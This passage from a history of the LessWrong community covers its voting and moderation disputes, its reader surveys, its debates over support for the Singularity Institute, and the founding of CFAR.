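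The karma penalty made some sense as a way to protect the quality of discussion, since regulars who lose karma for answering a fool will answer less often. But unpopular opinions could reach −3 as well as foolish ones. Anyone who controlled three accounts could also push a new comment to −3, so that people who replied to it would lose karma. Some users replied that the extra accounts would need karma of their own before they could downvote, though others thought the accounts could get it by posting harmless comments and upvoting one another. A critic with long experience of software suggested applying the penalty only when the author of the downvoted comment had negative karma for the past 30 days, which would have protected a regular user who wrote one unpopular comment.

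A user's karma had been the sum of the votes on their writing, with posts weighted more heavily, but the charge made it also depend on whom they chose to answer.

On 23 December 2012, after someone had posted what several users described as open advocacy of violence against real people, Yudkowsky proposed another rule and asked for comments. It would let moderators delete anything that advocated or asked about violence against identifiable people or groups, excluding aliens and the imaginary victims in philosophical thought experiments. He also considered letting administrators remove discussion of other crimes for which middle-class people are actually punished. He argued that such posts made LessWrong look bad and that nobody planning a crime should discuss it on the internet.

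In the replies to *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, users asked whether the rule covered hard cases such as war, abortion, suicide, communist revolution, or higher taxes, which the state collects by force if necessary. One asked what the part about crimes would have forbidden 250 years ago. Another answered that even an abolitionist group would have been right to stop its members from shouting their plans in the town square. A third thought it would still have been worth arguing in public that freeing slaves by force was moral.

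Many critics cared less about violence than about the policy's motive, because they had come to LessWrong to discuss what was true without worrying about how it looked. One student who had planned to give the Singularity Institute about $100 now had doubts, mainly because Yudkowsky seemed to dismiss objections instead of considering them. Other users thought the policy was sensible, and some preferred a moderator's judgement to any fixed rule. A commenter who seems to have written the offending post suggested dull, standard wording about illegal activity that moderators could cite without sounding like censors.

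Yudkowsky followed this with a post titled *Deletion policy* on 26 December. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky worried about the site's image because it reflected on the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. In February 2013 Yudkowsky announced an official "uncensored" thread for LessWrong users on Reddit. This was a reasonable compromise, since users could say things there that they could not say on LessWrong, without his institute having to host them.

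### Did votes reward quality or agreement?

Users started asking this within weeks of the launch. One participant in the 2009 discussion under CannibalSmith's guide found that high-scoring comments were reasonably often good, but thought that karma rewarded frequent posting at least as much as good posting. Karma is a sum, not an average, so a hundred comments that score 1 point each earn as much as five that score 20 each.

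CannibalSmith's own rule was that people should vote up what they wanted to see at the top of the page and vote down what they did not want there. Another user worked out what would happen if everyone followed this. If n people vote and a fraction p of them vote in favour,

score = n × (2p − 1)

If 8 of 20 voters favour a comment and the other 12 vote against it, its score is −4 and the software collapses it. Most readers would then not see a comment that 40 percent of voters thought deserved a place at the top. On a divisive question, a minority opinion could disappear from view even if everyone voted honestly.

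One user watched the scores of their own comments for some days and concluded that voters often tried to correct a score. They upvoted a comment if its score seemed too low, or downvoted it if the score seemed too high, without feeling strongly about it. This would have protected some unpopular comments. But existing scores could also mislead people. In March 2009, Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor, admitted feeling driven to upvote a bland comment because it already had a high score.

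In an experiment on another site, published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a single false vote at the start. Comments with a false upvote ended up with scores about 25 percent higher on average, while other users soon cancelled out the false downvotes. LessWrong users may have behaved differently, but there is no obvious reason to think they did.

In the *Spring 2010 Meta Thread* (2010), a user reported having written a new site setting that would hide commenters' names and scores. It built on an earlier tool called the anti-kibitzer. Such tools let readers judge a comment without knowing who wrote it or what others thought of it.

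One user later complained that people were voting down polite, well-written posts until they disappeared, merely for opposing the site's favourite positions. Another, who had always read LessWrong with names and scores hidden, thought those posts lost votes because they were badly argued by the site's standards. This testimony is useful, but the tool that hid names and scores could not hide an argument's conclusion. The standards also came largely from Yudkowsky, so someone who had not accepted the Sequences could easily fail to meet them.

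Yudkowsky's own scores suggest that users did not simply vote for the founder. In riceissa's list, his posts from 2009 to 2013 range from −2, for a suggestion that people slow down a little, to 149, for an essay on procrastination. His deletion policy has 15 points and the uncensored thread has 60. Users could keep voting for years, so these are not exactly the scores of the time. Users also gave one of the site's highest scores to a long criticism of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, which would be very surprising if votes had measured only agreement with Yudkowsky. But Karnofsky was careful, well informed and already respected, so his success does not show how voters treated an unknown user with the same opinions and less skill.

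The evidence suggests that good arguments usually did well, but that arguments for unpopular conclusions had to meet a higher standard. In 2009, users discussed letting people vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agreed with it. At least one participant wanted to adopt the idea, but the site was still short of programmers.

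## Who read LessWrong and how they found it

About a third of the people who answered LessWrong's 2012 readers' survey had no account, which they would have needed to vote on the site. Most of the evidence about this wider audience comes from surveys that Scott Alexander ran. He reported 166 responses in *survey results* in May 2009. The 2011 survey drew 1,090 responses in 33 days, the 2012 survey drew 1,195 in 23 days, and the 2013 survey drew 1,636 in 40 days.

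### What the surveys can show

Readers chose whether to take the survey, so the answers describe only those who noticed it and were willing to fill in a long questionnaire. The answers don't show how many other readers there were or how those readers differed. Comparisons between years are somewhat more reliable, because similar kinds of people probably answered each time.

In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander noted that 165 respondents had reported zero karma and 406 had skipped the question, so he could confirm only 519 as people who posted on the site. The next year he asked respondents directly how they took part. About 46 percent only read, 30 percent had commented but never posted, and 9 percent had written for Main.

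He also learned in 2012 that several friends deeply involved in the community had not heard of the survey. One of them mostly used the chat channel and another only went to meetups. Vladimir Nesov, a regular user, had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented.

Alexander's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people he could have reached. He thought the 2012 respondents included 500 who had answered in 2011, 400 who had been around then but had not answered, and 300 newcomers. So 500 of the 900 older readers had taken the 2011 survey. If that fraction held for everyone,

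readers in 2011 = 1,090 ÷ (500 / 900) ≈ 2,000

Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many of the animals they catch already carry a tag. The true number was probably higher, because people keen enough to answer in 2012 were more likely than others to have answered in 2011.

Respondents reported an average IQ of 146 in 2009 and between 138 and 140 in the later surveys. Many users did not believe these figures, and they were argued over every year. In 2013 Alexander picked out 101 people who had taken a reputable test after the age of 15. Their average was 139, and he concluded that the figures "should be presumed accurate". His check suggests that bad online tests were not the reason for the high average. But only 506 of the 1,636 respondents gave an IQ, and people with high scores are more likely to know them and want to report them. The average for all readers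 may have been a good deal lower.

### Routes to the site

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| A link on another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| HPMOR | 18.0% | 22.1% | 24.4% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| A search engine | 8.8% | – | 9.0% |

The number of readers who came from Overcoming Bias fell only slightly, from 302 in 2011 to 285 in 2013. Their share of the readership fell mainly because other people arrived.

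No single blog sent many readers. People most often named Common Sense Atheism, with 18 mentions in 2011 and 33 in 2013. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, had by then become head of the Singularity Institute. Hacker News was a close second, and most other blogs had sent one or two people each. Only one person in each of those years had heard of LessWrong through a school course.

HPMOR brought in more new readers than any other source. The number of respondents who had come through it rose from 196 in 2011 to 400 in 2013, which accounts for 37 percent of the growth in responses.

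Yudkowsky published "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality" (HPMOR) on a large fan fiction site under the pen name "Less Wrong", so readers saw LessWrong's name beside the title. In the story, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry has grown up reading science books. He arrives at the school of magic determined to find out by experiment how magic works.

Many chapters teach an idea from the Sequences. In the eighth, "Positive Bias", Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and asks her to find it by proposing other sets of three. She proposes sets that fit her guess, Harry confirms that each one obeys the rule, and she announces a rule that is too narrow. Harry's rule is any three numbers in increasing order, which she could have discovered only by trying a set that her own guess ruled out. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the task in 1960, and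 most of his subjects made the same mistake.

Yudkowsky's author's notes directed readers who wanted to learn Harry's methods to LessWrong. There they could find "Positive Bias: Look Into the Dark", an August 2007 essay about the same experiment, with links to other essays in the Sequences. The story was a serial, and readers sometimes waited months for a new chapter. While they waited, they could discuss their theories about the plot in LessWrong threads, which gave them a reason to open an account.

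This worked on at least several hundred people, but the surveys cannot show how often it failed, because people who read the story and ignored the notes never saw the questionnaire. In 2012 about 8 percent of respondents had never heard of the Sequences, and Alexander recommended them in his report of the results. HPMOR changed the mix of readers less than he had expected. Women made up 14 percent of those who came through the story, compared with about 10 percent of all respondents.

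### How fast the audience grew

Survey responses grew about sevenfold between 2009 and 2012, but traffic probably grew less. In November 2008 Overcoming Bias had a little over 250,000 pageviews a month. LessWrong had 8.2 million unique pageviews in 2012, or about 685,000 a month. Unique pageviews count repeated views of a page during one visit only once, so total pageviews were higher, and LessWrong at its height had at least 2.7 times the traffic Overcoming Bias had in 2008. LessWrong may have had fewer readers than Overcoming Bias in its first months, in which case its own traffic grew by more than that. A three- to sevenfold increase in traffic from 2009 to 2012 seems a reasonable estimate.

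Most of that growth had happened by the end of 2011. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* counted 52.2 million pageviews over nearly eight years and dated the start of a general decline to early 2012. Survey responses kept rising, and Alexander received 1,506 in the first 23 days of the 2013 survey, 26 percent more than in the entire 2012 survey, which also ran for 23 days. But the number of respondents who had posted in Main barely changed, from 102 in 2012 to 103 in 2013. Turnout is also a poor measure of activity, since *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* listed 3,083 responses for 2016, when the site was close to its low point.

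The average time respondents reported spending on the site also fell, from 31 minutes a day in 2009 to 21 in 2011, 19 in 2012 and 13 in 2013. More casual readers may have joined while the early ones kept their habits, so the drop does not prove that anyone lost interest.

Google counted nearly 1.8 million unique visitors in 2012. That overstates the number of people, since someone who used two devices would normally be counted twice, but it is still more than a thousand times the number who answered the survey. Most of these visitors must have read a page or two and left. The most viewed page that year, apart from the site's two main index pages, was Muehlhauser's "How to Be Happy", with about 229,000 views. Over the whole period up to 2017, it was "Don't Get Offended", a post with only 32 points that ranked high in Google searches for its title. Searches probably brought in much of this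 passing traffic, but only about 9 percent of the people who stayed long enough to answer a survey.

### Who the respondents were

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Women | 3% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Living in the United States | – | – | 55% | 55% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | – | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Students | – | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| Field is computing, including AI | – | 38% | 38% | 40% |
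| Liberal | 38% | 34% | 36% | 35% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Socialist | 12% | 27% | 28% | 31% |
| Atheist | 85% | 83% | 83% | 79% |

The 2009 figures for politics and religion leave out people who gave no usable answer. A dash marks a figure that Alexander did not publish.

The typical respondent was a man in his twenties who worked with computers or was still a student, and who did not believe in God. Women made up 3 percent of respondents in 2009, which dismayed one woman who commented on the results, because she had not known the minority she belonged to was so small. The share of women roughly tripled by 2011, rose again to 10 percent in 2012 and then levelled off.

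The median age barely changed in more than four years. If the same people had stayed, it would have approached 30, so young readers must have kept arriving while older ones left or stopped answering the surveys. In 2013 only 39 percent of respondents said they had taken an earlier survey.

Readers' politics changed more, with libertarians falling from the largest group to the third largest and the share of socialists more than doubling. The questionnaire used the Scandinavian countries as its example of socialism. A reader who analysed the 2011 data found that libertarians tended to have been around longer, but not to have higher karma or to have read more of the Sequences. He guessed that many of them had come from Overcoming Bias, which leaned libertarian, and that later arrivals included more people from outside the United States. This suggests that the audience changed because different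 people joined, not because members changed their minds.

### Were they less overconfident?

Each survey asked respondents a factual question and how confident they were in their answer. In 2011 the question was when Newton's *Principia* was published. Respondents were 34 percent confident on average, and 42 percent of them were right. In 2012 they were asked to guess, to within 20 years, when Thomas Bayes was born. Their average confidence was again 34 percent, but about 16 percent were right. Alexander called the result "atrocious" and wondered what they were all doing there if they had not learned to avoid the bias that is easiest to measure. Respondents did just as badly in 2013 on a question about the population of Europe.

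Several users objected that a single question cannot test this. If a thousand people each give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads and it lands tails, they are all wrong without being overconfident. Bayes was born earlier than most people would guess, so nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the good result of 2011.

It does less to explain why experienced members did no better than newcomers on the same question. In 2012 Alexander looked at about 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma, and in 2013 at 162 people with more than 500 karma who had read most or all of the Sequences. Both groups were about as overconfident as everyone else, though the groups were small.

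### What they believed about AI

Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. In 2011, 180 people (16.5 percent) chose unfriendly AI, while 194 chose an engineered pandemic and 89 a natural one. Nuclear war got 151 votes, ecological collapse 145, and economic or political collapse 134. In the next two surveys, AI got 13.5 and 14.2 percent and fell to third place, behind environmental collapse. The two kinds of pandemic together rose to almost a third of the votes.

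In all four surveys, the median respondent put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 20 percent. Most respondents expected something other than AI to cause it.

Respondents' median date for the Singularity moved 22 years later in less than five years, from 2067 in the 2009 survey to 2080 in 2011 and 2089 in 2013. Alexander had told people to leave the question blank if they did not expect a Singularity, so the medians leave out the firmest doubters. In 2009 he also asked whose version of the Singularity people accepted. Of the 114 with an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson.

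The reader who analysed the 2011 data combined karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into one measure of involvement. More involved people were more likely to name AI as the greatest danger, and they expected the Singularity sooner. The survey cannot show whether the essays persuaded them or whether people who already found the argument convincing read more and stayed longer.

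Even among committed readers, those who chose AI were a minority. In 2011, 420 respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. If all 180 people who chose AI were in this group, they would have made up only 43 percent of it.

One reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute. Another answered that if 83.5 percent had chosen AI, people would have taken it as proof of groupthink. Others pointed out that the question understated concern about AI. Someone could think a pandemic more likely and still fear AI more, expect AI to become dangerous only after 2100, or want a Friendly AI mainly as protection against the other disasters.

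In 2012, survey respondents reported giving an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, but at least three-quarters of them gave nothing. The average implies a total of nearly $300,000 from the 961 people who answered the question, most of it evidently from a few large donors.

LessWrong was therefore only partly an AI risk community. A core group took the danger very seriously, and some of them funded work on it, but a much larger audience had come for the essays on reasoning, the advice on happiness and procrastination, or the Harry Potter story. One respondent in 2012 described the site as social skills philosophers and AI theorists "not noticing each other".

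## The dispute over how much LessWrong should serve the Singularity Institute

LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted it to teach people to reason better about anything. He also hoped it would attract people and money to the Singularity Institute's work on AI. He was open about both aims, but users never agreed on how much the site should serve the second.

Alexander Kruel, a German user who wrote as XiXiDu, said that everything in the community revolved around the risk from self-improving AI. Another user replied that LessWrong was not the Singularity Institute's blog, and that everything revolved around the purpose given in its full title, "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Kruel answered that the institute's logo was in the top right corner of the page.

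### Money, staff and appeals

The institute paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote the Sequences. In 2010 a user offered to give $50 to charity if somebody could show that he earned far more than researchers at comparable nonprofits. Another user reported in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that, according to its tax return, the institute had paid him $88,610 in 2008. That was more than the median income in the town where he lived and nearly half the total of the three salaries on the return, but nobody produced the figures for other nonprofits needed to settle the bet. People who gave money for work on AI had therefore also paid for a lot of writing about reasoning, which anyone could read for free.

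Other staff were active on the site too. Anna Salamon wrote for it, and Michael Vassar, the institute's president, joined discussions. Luke Muehlhauser was a popular LessWrong author before he became the institute's head in late 2011.

Yudkowsky brought up fundraising within weeks of the launch, while his ban on discussing AI was still in force. In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", from March 2009, he described an appeal he had once run by email for a nonprofit "that may not be named". Donors told him privately that they had given, while people who refused explained why on the mailing list, so everyone else saw only the refusals. In the synagogue of his childhood, by contrast, members had announced their pledges aloud. The essay advised people who agree with something to say so in public. It is part of *The Craft and the Community*, a series from March and April 2009 about how to build rationalist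 groups.

In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. LessWrong users wrote in the comments how much they had given, and others voted those comments up. One user joked that the institute had found a way to make money from LessWrong by selling karma.

The institute expected to need much more than this. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), its representatives said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year with the right team.

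LessWrong also showed signs of independence from the institute. Hanson, the institute's best-known opponent on AI, was one of the first administrators, and users could post and vote without accepting Yudkowsky's views on it. Most survey respondents thought some other disaster was more likely than one caused by AI and had not donated to the institute.

### Yudkowsky's case for teaching first

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in two essays from early 2009. His argument can be set out in four steps:

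1. What happens with AI may decide the whole future of humanity, and nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI safe.
2. The subject is strange, and the stakes are too large for people to grasp, so ordinary habits of thought lead them astray.
3. Few people reason well enough to judge the problem, but more could learn to.
4. Some of those who learn will decide to help, even if most do not.

He concluded that he should teach reasoning for its own sake and accept that most of the benefit would go elsewhere.

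The first step comes from "The Thing That I Protect", which he published two days before he announced the ban. In an earlier essay, he had told readers that people reason best when they care about something more than about their current way of thinking. He had deliberately not named his own cause there, because doing so would have spoiled a point that applied to any cause. In the new essay, he said that his cause was a future for humanity much better than its past, and that Friendly AI was only the means. Since nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI, he had to rely on ordinary human reasoning to work on it, and he called this "the purpose of my art".

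In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", Yudkowsky extended the plan to other people's projects. He argued that campaigners for atheism or for legal marijuana also need a public that can face unwelcome facts, and that all these groups would gain if each taught a little general reasoning along with its own message. They would have to avoid promoting their own cause while teaching, and avoid treating the other groups as rivals for a fixed number of supporters.

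Made-up numbers show how the exchange would work. Suppose that a campaign to teach reasoning to 100 people wins three supporters for the cause that pays for it, and three for each of the other causes involved. For the same money, the cause could promote itself directly and win ten. Teaching is then a bad bargain for a cause on its own. But if five causes all teach, each of them gets

5 × 3 = 15 supporters

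which is better than ten. The difficulty is that a cause can do better still by promoting only itself while the other four teach:

4 × 3 + 10 = 22 supporters

Yudkowsky saw this problem and thought it would be easy to handle, because whoever ran the shared teaching material could stop mentioning any group that would not share.

This works only if supporters of several causes take part, and on LessWrong no others made an effort comparable to his. He still had a reason to go ahead, because by his account years of promoting the institute directly had achieved little, so the ten in the example may have been closer to zero for the institute. But in that case LessWrong was more one organisation's investment, which it generously let others use, than a common project of many causes.

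Yudkowsky also gave advice on how to ask for help. The head of an organisation, whom he did not name, had noticed that telling people "This is the best thing you can do" worked badly. The X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions, had done very well by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do." A claim to be the best needs far more proof, and it leads people to compare the cause with everything else they might support. Yudkowsky suggested keeping arguments about which cause deserves the most money in a separate forum for those who wanted them. LessWrong never had such a forum, so these arguments took place in front of everyone.

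The third of the four steps is the weakest. Yudkowsky had plenty of experience with people who reasoned badly about AI, but he had no independent test of who reasoned well. Someone who finished the Sequences and still thought the danger was remote might have failed to learn the lessons, or might have applied them correctly.

### Could users judge the institute fairly?

Yudkowsky himself had explained why it is dangerous to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. "The Bottom Line", from September 2007, describes an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the foot of a page that box B has the diamond and then fills the space above with reasons. The reasons may all be true, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion if the diamond had been in box A, so a buyer learns nothing from it.

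An institute that depends on donations for AI safety may be inclined to publish material that helps it raise money. The Singularity Institute's history is some evidence against this, since Yudkowsky was already on its payroll when he reversed his opinion about whether a superintelligence would be kind. The institute also did not employ LessWrong's users, though many of them had learned to reason from Yudkowsky, an employee of the organisation they were trying to judge.

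Kruel raised this difficulty in an August 2010 post asking whether he should believe the institute's claims. He was a donor with little formal education, and he said he could follow many of the arguments but could not tell whether they were well founded. To him, they seemed to rest on estimates supported only by other estimates, without any outside review. He also wondered why most others who knew the subject, such as Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were less worried than Yudkowsky. The post drew more than 600 comments.

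One complaint in the dispute was that the institute's case depended on a long chain of steps. If an argument has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely to be right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A defender of the institute replied in another discussion that its main arguments had a different structure, because several kinds of technology could each lead to the same broad outcome. Three independent routes, each with a 35 percent chance, would make the outcome more likely than not:

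1 − 0.65^3 ≈ 0.73

Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about which one applies. Nearly all routes to an AI disaster depend on the same two assumptions, that a machine could become much more capable than people and that it would have harmful goals. The routes are therefore not independent, and if either assumption is wrong, most of them fail together.

Yudkowsky first told Kruel to read the essays on quantum mechanics and then discuss them with his clever friends. He predicted that Kruel would find them "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong" and see that they had no secret reason for doubting the institute. In a later comment, Yudkowsky answered more directly about money, saying that Kruel should multiply the value of each outcome by the chance that the claim was true, then give to whichever cause came out highest per dollar.

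A user called multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics, took the first reply to mean that people should believe the institute because its staff were very clever. He answered with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group to help save humanity, but he was hopeless at politics. After one inconclusive presidential election, he asked whether France would no longer have a president. Several users objected that Yudkowsky had been talking about rationality, and that a man can be brilliant without being rational. Their correction is fair, but Yudkowsky was still asking a doubter to accept LessWrong's standards for whose doubts counted.

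Judging the arguments would be even harder for someone with less time than Kruel. In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, Kruel asked how a politician should decide whether to allow an AI project when the experts saw no danger and a fringe group predicted disaster. Another user had told him to "level up first", meaning he should learn enough to judge the arguments himself, and had added that they themselves did not try to settle questions in physics by watching physicists argue. But a person can learn physics from thousands of competing departments that gain nothing from a particular answer, whereas in 2010 the best-known course on how to think about AI risk came from the organisation asking for money to reduce it.

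### Did the institute's claims put people off?

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose, who wanted more people to take existential risk seriously, argued that Yudkowsky was making this less likely. As an example, he cited Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had said that Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one appeared.

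Most of the clever people multifoliaterose knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Multifoliaterose suggested that when people hear an incredible claim, they think less of the speaker and then of whatever else the speaker supports, especially if they suspect him of wanting more status than he deserves. Others then avoid the subject so as not to seem associated with him. By this reasoning, a true claim can do harm if listeners have no way to check it.

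He concluded that a donation to the institute probably increased existential risk. Carl Shulman thought that the institute had, on balance, increased people's interest in the subject. The post argued that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money and promise to give it only if the staff took more care over what they said.

Several readers were more worried about LessWrong itself. A newcomer who said he should have been easy to win over wrote that the quarrel over Roko's post, a few weeks earlier, would make the site look like a cult to anyone who did not know it. Another reader complained that too few new posts were about reasoning and too many were about AI, evolutionary psychology or cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them.

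One defence of these subjects was that they teach people not to dismiss an idea merely because it sounds absurd. The reader who had complained replied that absurd-sounding ideas backed by a great deal of data would teach this better. He was right about this, because someone who learns that moving clocks run slow finds out that a strange idea can be true and can also check the evidence, which was not possible with predictions about superintelligence.

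A different user was thinking of leaving because he cared about game theory and the theory of computation, not AI, biases or existential risk. He asked where else he could go. The mathematical physicist John Baez recommended his own new blog in the comments, and others urged the user to stay and write about what he liked.

Defenders of the institute did not think it should tone down its claims. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one of them recalled watching video debates and expecting Yudkowsky to avoid a question he could not answer without sounding mad. Each time, Yudkowsky answered plainly and sounded reasonable. The same reader would have stopped listening if he had caught Yudkowsky hiding his views. Multifoliaterose's proposal does not necessarily require people to hide their views, since they can leave out a boast without lying.

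In another reply, the writer, evidently Yudkowsky, said he would "rather have a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who thought "oh, cool" and did nothing. He was mainly interested in the top 5 percent of readers, though he also cared how many readers there were in total. This preference fits badly with his 2009 advice to present a cause as a cool thing to do. It also assumes that the best readers are the least likely to be put off, but multifoliaterose's experience with mathematicians suggested otherwise. According to multifoliaterose, who was unsure he had understood correctly, Vassar thought people deterred by such remarks were too irrational to be worth having.

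A newcomer wondered why ordinary people's opinions mattered if a small group of specialists was going to solve the problem. For fundraising, the newcomer argued, someone who thought the institute was mad was no worse than someone who had never heard of it, so strong, divisive claims might even bring in more money. Someone replied that officials, investors and students choosing a career would all affect what happened, and that such claims might put off any of them.

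Nobody measured how many people left because of the discussion of AI. Readership grew quickly from 2009 to 2011, so the subject can't have driven away everyone who came for the essays on reasoning. But the surveys could not reach people who visited once, found the site strange and never returned.

### Teaching or recruitment?

A comment on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* shows how Yudkowsky's essays brought supporters to the institute. The commenter first heard of the institute on Overcoming Bias, where the About page listed it as Yudkowsky's employer. He admired the essays on reasoning and decided that Yudkowsky knew how to think, so he was ready to listen when Yudkowsky made strange claims about AI.

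Yudkowsky had hoped this would happen, but it worried critics who did not think that trust earned by writing about psychology should carry over to AI. He had at least been open about the plan, which he called a "not-so-hidden agenda". Anyone who read the 2009 essays would have known about it, though someone who arrived through a search engine or a Harry Potter story might not have.

The teaching could also affect how people gave. Yudkowsky taught people to "shut up and multiply", meaning to trust the arithmetic of probabilities and outcomes over their feelings about them. Multifoliaterose, signing himself Jonah S., argued about this in August 2010 on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Paul Crowley, the LessWrong user who had called the Sequences unoriginal, told him that a donor need not be confident that a gift will reduce the risk, as long as it reduces the risk on average by enough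 to matter. Jonah S. agreed in principle, but thought that donors who rely on such averages must be especially careful to check that the organisation is doing any good.

Crowley's point is correct, and a reader who accepts it can no longer turn down the institute's appeal simply because the plan will probably fail, as most people would. The reader has to estimate a very small probability, and the institute was the main source of information about it.

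### How critics fared in 2010

Multifoliaterose followed his post with three more in the next week, which GreaterWrong lists with 40, 28 and 20 points. If they counted as main posts under the rules of the time, they earned him 880 karma. Some of the votes may have come later, but users clearly did not vote the criticism down.

He himself was less satisfied. He complained that a comment of his had received three downvotes and disappeared from view, and that the institute's staff dismissed criticism whenever they doubted the critic. That October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he took some of the blame. He had told the institute to pay more attention to public relations but had neglected his own, and had lost the respect of some of the people he wanted to influence. In 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying that his picture of the institute in 2010 had been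 somewhat unrepresentative. He still considered his concerns legitimate, but less important than he had believed, and said they no longer applied.

### Holden Karnofsky's critique as a test

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained on LessWrong why he advised donors not to support the institute. He argued that it had neglected the possibility of building AI that only gives advice, as a map program suggests a route, and that its own plan might make disaster more likely. He also thought its staff had achieved too little to justify their self-confidence.

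This post was the highest-scoring on LessWrong for years and drew more than a thousand comments. Many users praised its care and clarity even where they disagreed with it. If the site had existed mainly to protect the institute, the post would probably have done badly.

The institute's staff were polite too. Karnofsky had sent Muehlhauser a draft and, with his permission, published Muehlhauser's reply alongside the criticism. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. In June Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, then answered the argument about AI that only gives advice. He thought the idea deserved discussion, but objected that it was one of many proposals and that the institute could hardly have answered them all in advance. In July Muehlhauser published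 a long reply about the organisation, in which he accepted that it had been badly run and listed what he had changed.

This is good evidence that users would reward dissent, but Karnofsky was an unusually easy critic to welcome because he already took the danger seriously and could influence large donors. Readers who were proud of changing their minds also had a reason to be seen applauding him.

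Users in the same discussion responded differently to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whom Yudkowsky had banned from SL4 in 2006. Loosemore wrote that the institute was like a cult and ruthlessly suppressed dissent. Users asked whether the old quarrel had clouded his judgement, and one remarked that people who complain of persecution by moderators usually leave out part of the story. Another agreed that Yudkowsky had been unusually hostile to him but did not think this was typical. Somebody else asked to read Loosemore's work.

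A few weeks before, Loosemore had said on Facebook that LessWrong had sent all his comments in one thread to the trash. Muehlhauser replied there that users had only voted the comments down until the software collapsed them, and called Loosemore's account "misleading to the point of being dishonest". Muehlhauser was right about the software, but he also brought up the ban from six years earlier, which was irrelevant. The comparison with Karnofsky is imperfect, because Loosemore's accusation was much angrier and had less support. But it suggests that a critic needed to be accurate and patient to get a good hearing, and that it helped not to have quarrelled with Yudkowsky before.

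Readers still donated despite the applause for Karnofsky's criticism, judging by the donations they reported in that November's survey. But the few large donors who probably gave most of the money may have decided whether to give long before they read him.

### A separate organisation for teaching

The Singularity Institute had also been teaching people in person, and by 2011 it had what GiveWell's interview calls a "Rationality Bootcamp". This made the old problem more acute, because the camp's students were guests of an organisation that wanted help with AI. In 2012 the institute moved this work to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Salamon left the institute to found CFAR with several others, including Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host who became its president.

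The split had advantages for both sides. CFAR could teach people who had no interest in superintelligence and ask for money from donors who cared only about education. The institute could concentrate on research and drop a programme that made its purpose hard to explain.

CFAR taught mostly in workshops lasting a few days. In one exercise, students imagined that a plan had already failed. If the failure did not surprise them, they worked out its most likely cause, changed the plan and tried again. The exercise is as useful for finishing a degree as for AI research, and students could learn it without hearing about the Singularity.

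The two organisations were separate in law and in the classroom, but they remained close. They worked from the same offices in Berkeley, shared friends and donors, and recruited many of their people through LessWrong. Yudkowsky had also helped develop CFAR's early lessons. At the end of 2013, Salamon wrote that CFAR's founders wanted to produce people who were competent, reasoned well and tried to do good, because such people were needed to address the world's largest problems. Her argument was close to Yudkowsky's of 2009, but did not include the claim that AI was the largest problem.

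CFAR gave up this neutrality in December 2016, when Salamon announced that it would concentrate on improving people's thinking about existential risk, especially AI safety. She still wanted it to teach honest reasoning rather than push students towards a conclusion, since people who had merely been persuaded would be of little use on a problem nobody understood. She summed up the new position as "rationality for its own sake for the sake of existential risk". Some LessWrong users welcomed the candour. Others thought CFAR had been valuable because it did not favour a cause. Salamon wrote a second post ten days later to discuss what they feared losing.

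## Local meetups and shared houses

Between 2010 and 2013, LessWrong readers in dozens of cities tried to organize their own weekly gatherings so they could see one another outside CFAR workshops.

Readers began meeting in person through Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky invited them to a dinner in Millbrae, near San Francisco, in February 2008. In April 2009 Hanson came to New York for a conference on prediction markets and arranged an evening gathering there. About 15 people came, and one handed out business cards so that he could start a mailing list. The New Yorkers kept meeting, and *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)* (mingyuan, Ravid and Multicore, 2021) describes their group as the oldest local community.

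### From a notice to a regular group

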